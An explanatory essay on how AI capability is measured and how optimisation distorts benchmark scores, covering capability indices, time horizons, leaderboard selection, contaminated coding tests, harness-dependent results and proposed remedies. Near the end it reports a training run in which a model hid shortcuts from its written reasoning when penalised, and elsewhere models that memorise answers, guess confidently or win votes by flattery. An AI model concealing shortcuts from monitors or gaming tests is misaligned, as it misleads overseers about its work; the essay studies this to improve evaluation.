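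Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The time horizon has been harder to keep up to date. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which described the capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but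 the systems were weaker at tasks that needed judgment.

### Are the steps equal?

Epoch describes its index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, like Celsius. Critics reply that there is no good scale for measuring capability, because the intervals come from the curve Epoch assumes rather than from the AI systems.

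Suppose three systems score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve makes the two gaps in estimated capability between them equal. A curve based on the normal distribution would make the second gap about 9% smaller than the first, while one based on the Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, would make it almost twice as large. All three curves rank the systems in the same order, and the critics say that other curves can fit benchmark data as well as the logistic curve. They admit that the choice of curve hardly changes the overall picture. Even replacing every index value with the system's rank leaves a similar graph.

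They worry more that people design benchmarks around the systems available at the time. In 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At about the same time, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The index then began to rise faster. The systems may have improved faster, or the newer tests may have been more sensitive to what reasoning models do well.

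Epoch found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, though not in WeirdML, a separate coding benchmark. The critics answer that METR's tasks have a similar break, between a set of very short software tasks and much longer ones. If a long task has 30 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 97% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 40% to 55%. Steady improvement would then look faster once systems reached the long tasks. This explanation fits the data but isn't proven, and a real acceleration would also fit.

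The exponential curve may also reflect how people's completion times grow with difficulty as much as how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, while a more able person is faster by a roughly constant factor. If so, taking the logarithm of the horizon undoes the exponential and leaves steady progress. But equal steps in the logarithm may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

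The problem affects claims about how fast AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, based partly on Anthropic's progress on the index. Suppose a company's best systems score 140, 150 and 170 in successive years. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. If every 5 points doubles the horizon, the same systems might have horizons of 1, 4 and 64 hours, so the yearly gain has grown twentyfold, from 3 hours to 60. If the last 20 points represent only as much improvement as the 10 before them, there has been no acceleration.

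Some claims about speed survive this objection. A smooth change of scale stretches a graph by nearly the same factor just before a given date as just after it, so a slope that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. The choice of scale affects only comparisons between distant parts of the scale. To explain away a sudden bend, the critics have to point to a change in the tests at that date, so their case depends heavily on the join between old and new benchmarks.

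Another response is to stop using most benchmarks to measure how much capability has grown. A typical benchmark is a loose collection of tasks. If a system solves 60 more of 300 mathematics problems than its predecessor, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 need. Such a score can be used to rank systems roughly or to show that one has reached a milestone, but it can't show that progress is speeding up. People who take this view prefer natural units, which are quantities that exist outside the test, such as how much faster people work with AI, how much profit an agent earns, or how long a task takes a person. Natural units make a number easier to interpret, but they don't make it proportional to capability.

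### How much depends on the tasks and the people?

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. METR (2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, but judged the better set worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". It therefore accepts that the new tasks slightly changed what it was measuring, as well as how accurately it measured it.

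The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole curve without changing its growth rate. An error that gets larger on harder tasks would change the growth rate. That could happen if METR gave those tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

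### Which questions can the scores answer?

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a list of four purposes for AI evaluations: improving a system during development, choosing one to buy, deciding whether one is ready for use, and finding out what systems can do in general. Epoch's stated aim, comparing models over long periods, is closest to the fourth. METR's mission is to assess catastrophic risks from autonomous AI systems and help people make good decisions about developing them. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) points out that people with quite different aims also use METR's graph. The venture capital firm Sequoia used it as a reason to bet on AI agents.

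The index is well suited to ranking general-purpose systems, since a ranking only needs scores that put systems in the right order. Epoch requires results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a system, and runs some of the tests itself because companies may report only their best results. It warns that a specialised system may score low even if it excels at its speciality, so a hospital that wants software to read X-rays would learn little from the index. Rankings also hold only within one version of the scale. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use and added many private benchmarks, and according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

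Both measures can help with forecasting, as long as the forecast is about the measure itself. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the prediction much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks.

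Suppose somebody in February 2026 wanted to predict when AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours, the starting point that month, takes 3.8 doublings. The predicted date is June 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, and January 2027 if each takes 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. If all the human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the June date would move by about five months. A forecaster can work with errors of this size. Sequoia extended the curve much further, to tasks that would take an expert a century, which nobody can time.

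Estimates of labour value based on time horizons need to account for METR's warning that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do a professional's daily work. The people METR timed were more like new hires or freelancers, so they took longer than employees who know a project well would. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, involve no colleagues, and have answers that a computer can check.

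Danger depends on how people would use a system. The system with a 2-hour horizon completes an 8-hour task 20% of the time. A criminal who can try ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. A hospital that needs 99% reliability could trust the same system only with tasks of about a minute. These users need to know about different parts of the curve, and a single horizon describes neither part well. The attempts also aren't really independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so the criminal can't tell from METR's headline figure whether trying again would help.

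### Who decides whether the work is good enough?

METR usually counts code as a success if it passes automatic checks. In August 2025 it compared this rule with human review of the same code. An AI agent attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the projects' own tests. Yet none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to add to the project, often because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was hard to maintain. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

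Which of the two rules is better depends on what the score is for. Automatic tests are a reasonable way to find out whether an agent can solve the technical problem, which is useful to a programmer who is happy to tidy up the code. The maintainer of a busy project wants to know how many changes need no further work. A company that gives that maintainer the test pass rate will mislead them, even if every test ran correctly.

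The Remote Labor Index measures AI agents' work from the client's point of view. Agents attempt real freelance projects that people were paid to do, and their score is the percentage of projects on which human judges consider their work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

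Fable 5.2 is only 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, but it succeeds on about twice as many freelance projects. Both results can be right because a small improvement in capability can bring many projects up to the standard at once. The standard suits some purposes better than others. Work slightly worse than a professional's counts as a failure, though a client might gladly accept it at a fiftieth of the price. A client who can't tell good work from bad would still have to pay someone to check all of it, including the 41% that needs no correction.

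METR's November update went further by including work that only people could judge. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A graph based only on tasks that a computer can check would not have shown either result.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

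Many benchmarks have names like "reasoning" or "safety", but someone has to decide what these words cover. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Branford and Kraft report that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or had no definition. For slightly less than half, the designers had published neither an argument nor any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A benchmark nobody has validated may still work, and it may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know whether yesterday's change broke something. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless.

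Defining the concept a benchmark measures may itself require a purpose. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how often a system will calculate correctly in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems as people do. The same benchmark could easily be valid for the engineer's purpose but not for the scientist's.

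In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are meant to measure. They ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by intended concept. If benchmarks do measure those concepts, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. After dropping eight benchmarks that could not separate the models or gave unreliable rankings, they found that this pattern often did not hold.

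Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as two benchmarks of the same ability agreed with each other. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label. Benchmarks also tended to agree more if they had the same format, such as multiple choice, and sharing a format mattered about twice as much as sharing a concept. The effect of the concept disappeared in one version of the analysis, which only distinguished benchmarks graded by another AI model from all the others.

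BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had only improved its model's reasoning.

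The study gives some support to a general index. If different ability tests rank systems nearly the same way, a single number loses little information about the ranking. But as Borsboom argued about human tests, a correlation doesn't show what causes the scores. Large models with more training may be better at everything. Desai and colleagues did not separate this general factor from the specific abilities. They point out that safety may have many parts, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made. For example, safety includes both refusing dangerous requests and not refusing harmless ones, and models that did well at the first tended to do badly at the second.

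### One quantity or many?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of assuming that an underlying intelligence explains a system's performance. They define generality as expected performance over a range of tasks. They note that systems that do well on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, aren't always the ones people prefer to use.

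Expected performance avoids that problem, but it depends on how often each task comes up, which would differ greatly between a law firm and a biology laboratory. Dhar and colleagues require a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but whether a sample is representative depends on which population of tasks it is meant to represent. They also suggest measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. By their formula, a system that can solve every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that can solve every task up to difficulty 10. So the formula can't replace a measure of how much a system can do.

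The ADeLe Team, whose method rates tasks by the abilities they require, objects to Epoch's index for two reasons. The index's scale depends on which systems and benchmarks are in the data, and a single dimension can't explain why a system succeeds at one task and fails at another. An ability that every current system has, or that none has, doesn't affect the differences between their scores. ADeLe instead defines 18 abilities in advance, such as attention and various kinds of knowledge, and estimates how much of each a system has. The team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would answer correctly on unfamiliar tasks, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.85. This is useful evidence that the profiles measure something real, although those models are now old.

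People who still hope for a single quantity can point to temperature, whose scale scientists improved along with their theories and instruments. AI systems are in some ways easier to study than people, because they don't get tired and researchers can reset them and repeat a test. Regular laws also relate the computing power used in training to how well a system predicts text. A theory connecting those laws to success at practical tasks might give a reason to prefer one scale of capability over the others.

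AI measurement is still much less developed than thermometry. Early thermometers at least shared two fixed points, including the boiling point of water. Measures of AI have no equivalent, and some show progress as a straight line while others show it as an exponential. Time horizons would also have difficulty meeting Regnault's test, which checks whether instruments of the same type agree. METR's two sets of tasks give results within 11% of each other for Opus 4.5, but the results differ by a factor of more than two for an early GPT-4.

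People can make decisions without waiting for such a theory. An insurer that wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks worse can look at the number of attacks, the size of claims and how well current systems do on hacking tests. Each of these measures has faults, and the insurer has to decide how much weight to give each one. But it can check its conclusion against next year's losses.

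## What happens when developers optimise AI capability scores?

A company whose AI system does well on a hacking test may win customers and investors, while an insurer gains nothing from the high score. Developers therefore have good reasons to raise scores. They choose which results to publish, adjust systems to suit particular tests, and may train a system with rewards that depend on a score. Each of these practices can make scores misleading in a different way, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

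### Choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A language model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The study found none from academic laboratories.

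Because of the regressional effect, the best of several scores is probably too high even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin covers 95% of the chance variation, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

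Companies can gain more when the versions differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 100 points if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 65, but 15 points if it is 10.

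Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as people keep voting. It denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

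New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, because a version's luck with earlier voters doesn't carry over to later ones. But they arrive after the launch, when journalists and buyers may already have seen the score. If a developer tested more than 10 versions of a model at once, Arena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. A company that tested exactly 10 identical copies would avoid the label, and its best score would still start about 15 points too high.

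More votes also can't show whether the winning version is better at anything useful. If it wins because it flatters people, later visitors will prefer it too. Arena holds that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model. That may be true if the aim is to please Arena's visitors, but a hospital that wants correct answers about drugs has a different aim. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the private testing looked like a classic case of gaming a leaderboard.

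A developer can also pick a different version for each test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 in coding and 90 in mathematics. The developer can report two genuine scores of 90, though neither version achieves both.

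### Adjusting a system to the test

Private testing also gives companies data they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved their performance on other tasks.

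Arena objects that the result is not evidence about the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores and live-site scores have a correlation of 98.6%. But as with surrogate endpoints in medicine, a correlation across models doesn't show that training which raises one score will raise the other as much.

Developers can also fit a system to a test without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard part of AI product launches. In each task, a system receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures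 frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the hardest tasks have faulty tests and that models have seen some of the answers.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The faulty tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

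The original fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2, for example, recalled one fix exactly from a snippet of the task's description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

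Faulty tests and memorised answers make each other worse. A system that has memorised the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, so memorisation helps most on tasks that skill alone can't solve. Near the top of the scale, a higher score increasingly suggests that a system has seen the answers. Scores lower down were more trustworthy, because 82 faulty tasks are too few to explain a rise from 30% to 60%.

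OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. By July it had estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation. Epoch AI's results page for the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

Developers can also raise a score by changing the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3, run by ARC Prize, tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for its predecessor, which scored 62.7% on the standard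 setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The higher score cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000, so it did not come from spending more.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that on the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse its work. OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with the new settings.

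The 70.3% measures how well Astra learns new games on the standard setup, which gives every model the same minimal equipment. It is the right figure for comparing Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on that setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 100% measures how well Astra does with the memory OpenAI can give it, which is probably closer to what an OpenAI customer wants to know. Someone who compares Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% will mistake a difference between setups for a difference between models, and wrongly conclude that Astra does better on the standard test.

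*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier model, used the 99.9% figure and declared the test saturated. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software around a model). That headline goes too far, because keeping track of one's own reasoning is useful for much more than this test, and a person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would play badly too.

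The objection applies more strongly to software built around the test. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If the designers of a harness study the games first, they deserve part of the credit for the score. Running the same harness on a new set of games would show how much.

### Rewarding the score in training

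A developer who trains a system to score well will get whatever behaviour the scoring rule favours, even if nobody wanted it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A model asked for a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it names a date and no chance if it declines. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will therefore tend to get models that guess when they don't know the answer.

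Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, just as heating pays only when the chance of frost exceeds the grower's cost ratio. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

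Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. When they don't know an answer, one model always guesses and the other always declines to answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
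| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. For the questions a model doesn't get right, the firm reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

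These differences suggest that a developer can do a lot to reduce guessing, but they don't show that accuracy-only scoring caused the high rates. Testing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model good, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose one model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another knows 30 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, the first model scores 40 and the second about 22. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the first scores 0 and the second about 7. A student looking for ideas might prefer the first model and a pharmacist the second.

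The penalty also works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. A model that is highly confident in a wrong answer will still give it and lose points. But unlike training on accuracy alone, training with the penalty at least rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Training can also spoil a measure that developers never intended to reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check, for example, whether a model is taking shortcuts instead of doing a task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them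 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them, and the training rewards both. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Do optimised scores still track real gains?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the decay of AI measures as inevitable. This is too general, since some scores have kept reflecting real progress even when developers optimised heavily for them. The article also claims that models adapt to a test while taking it, which is wrong for most AI systems because developers usually fix a model's internal settings before testing it.

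Mathematics is a good example, because there were strong reasons to suspect that scores were inflated. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, and agreed with Epoch AI to keep this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. They also report that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI has since reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier for GPT-6 Astra. But its models have also solved open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns ways of covering a network with loops so that each link belongs to exactly two of them. The models could not have memorised these solutions, because nobody had found them before, so much of the improvement in mathematics must be real, even if some scores were too high.

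ARC-AGI-3 gives similar evidence. Leading models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, Fable scored 79% on the standard setup, so a specially adapted harness can't explain that score.

Cognition, which makes the AI programmer Devin, has updated its own coding test. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it gives six models' scores on both the old and new versions.

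| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Five of the six models stay in the same order, so the old scores still partly predicted performance on the new tasks. SWE-2 falls from third place to last, and the two leaders pull far ahead of everyone else. One would expect this if the other four had fitted the old test more closely, but it could also happen if the leaders are better at difficult work. The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average, and Cognition made the grading stricter.

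One could separate these explanations by giving both versions of the test to models that were finished before the old version came out, since their developers could not have fitted them to it. Suppose those models score 10 points lower on the new version than on the old one, and a recent model scores 25 points lower. If the extra difficulty lowers all the models' scores by the same amount, about 15 points of the recent model's old score came from its fit to the old version.

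Issues in Science and Technology suggests four signs that a benchmark is decaying: sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, gains that don't appear in real-world outcomes, and evidence that test material has entered training. The first two also occur when several systems have genuinely mastered a test. The other two are better evidence of decay, because a real gain in skill should usually carry over to work outside the test and should not depend on having seen the answers.

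### Which remedies block which problem?

Hidden tests make it harder to memorise answers or tune a system to particular questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on private and semi-private task sets to reduce these risks. But hidden tests don't prevent selective publication, because a developer who can try 27 versions on one can still announce only the luckiest score. Even on the Arena, where visitors constantly write new prompts, the best of several private scores is too high.

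Errors are also harder to find in hidden tests. An outside programmer can notice that a coding task requires an unstated function name only if the task is published. Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the test, and the secret funding of FrontierMath shows why that trust matters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organisations for evaluation.

Manheim points out that a secret measure becomes less secret as people receive results and infer what the evaluators are measuring. It therefore works best when evaluators use it once and then replace it, as schools do with exam questions. Organisers of AI tests could publish retired tasks so that others can check past scores. But replacing tasks costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Issues in Science and Technology proposes giving every major evaluation an expiry date,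 after which people could keep using it only if someone showed that it still works.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing each question with each model's answer and score. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Such data can reveal tuning that a total score hides. Suppose a model's score rises from 70 to 80 out of 100. If all ten extra correct answers are to questions whose solutions are online, the model may have memorised them. If they are spread evenly across old and newly written questions, the model has probably become more capable.

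Publishing the questions makes it easier to train on them, a drawback the researchers consider manageable. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for an "audit trail" with every leaderboard: audit results, checks for leaked answers, the unstated requirements that tests depend on, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Someone choosing a coding tool to buy could then ignore the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

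The simplest remedy for selective publication is to publish every score. Singh and colleagues would forbid developers to withdraw any score from the Arena, including those of private versions, and would limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Readers who can see that a score is the best of 27 can allow for luck. Another remedy is to pick the best version on one set of votes and publish its score on a new set. This removes the luck of selection from the published score but still lets developers use the site to find their best model, as Arena's operators want.

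Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. Manheim gives the example of schools testing more subjects, which doesn't stop pupils from cheating. Similarly, three coding benchmarks drawn from public projects may all suffer from leaked answers. A developer who hasn't improved the code would find it harder to raise both an automatic test score and the share of changes that project maintainers accept. But people's judgments have weaknesses too, as when Arena visitors reward flattery.

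Manheim also recommends trying to game a measure on paper before adopting it. At Google, this would have meant asking how a model could reduce the penalty for shortcuts without taking fewer of them. It could stop mentioning them, which is easy to think of once somebody asks. Evaluators can also choose some of the weights after developers have submitted their systems, which makes it less rewarding to tune systems to the measure. Since this can look unfair, Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party choose the weights, and only for parts of a measure announced in advance.

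Manheim also suggests setting a standard instead of rewarding the highest score. If a hospital buys any system that answers 95% of its questions correctly, a developer has little reason to tune a system from 97% to 99%. But the standard may itself become a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which responded to a limit on crews' working hours by trying to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible.

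Some measures are most useful when nobody gains by improving the results. Manheim describes a phonics check in British schools that was meant to identify children at risk of reading badly. Officials later used it to judge teachers and schools, which gave teachers a reason to raise the scores. Google's policy of not penalising a model's written reasoning protects a diagnostic measure from the same change of use.

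Leaving a measure out of the reward may not stop it from becoming a target. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model without penalising their written reasoning, then releases the one whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts. Selecting on the measure has made it a target, and the chosen version may take fewer shortcuts or just mention fewer of them. It would be safer to choose by inspecting what the versions did on a sample of tasks, and to use their written reasoning only to investigate the failures.
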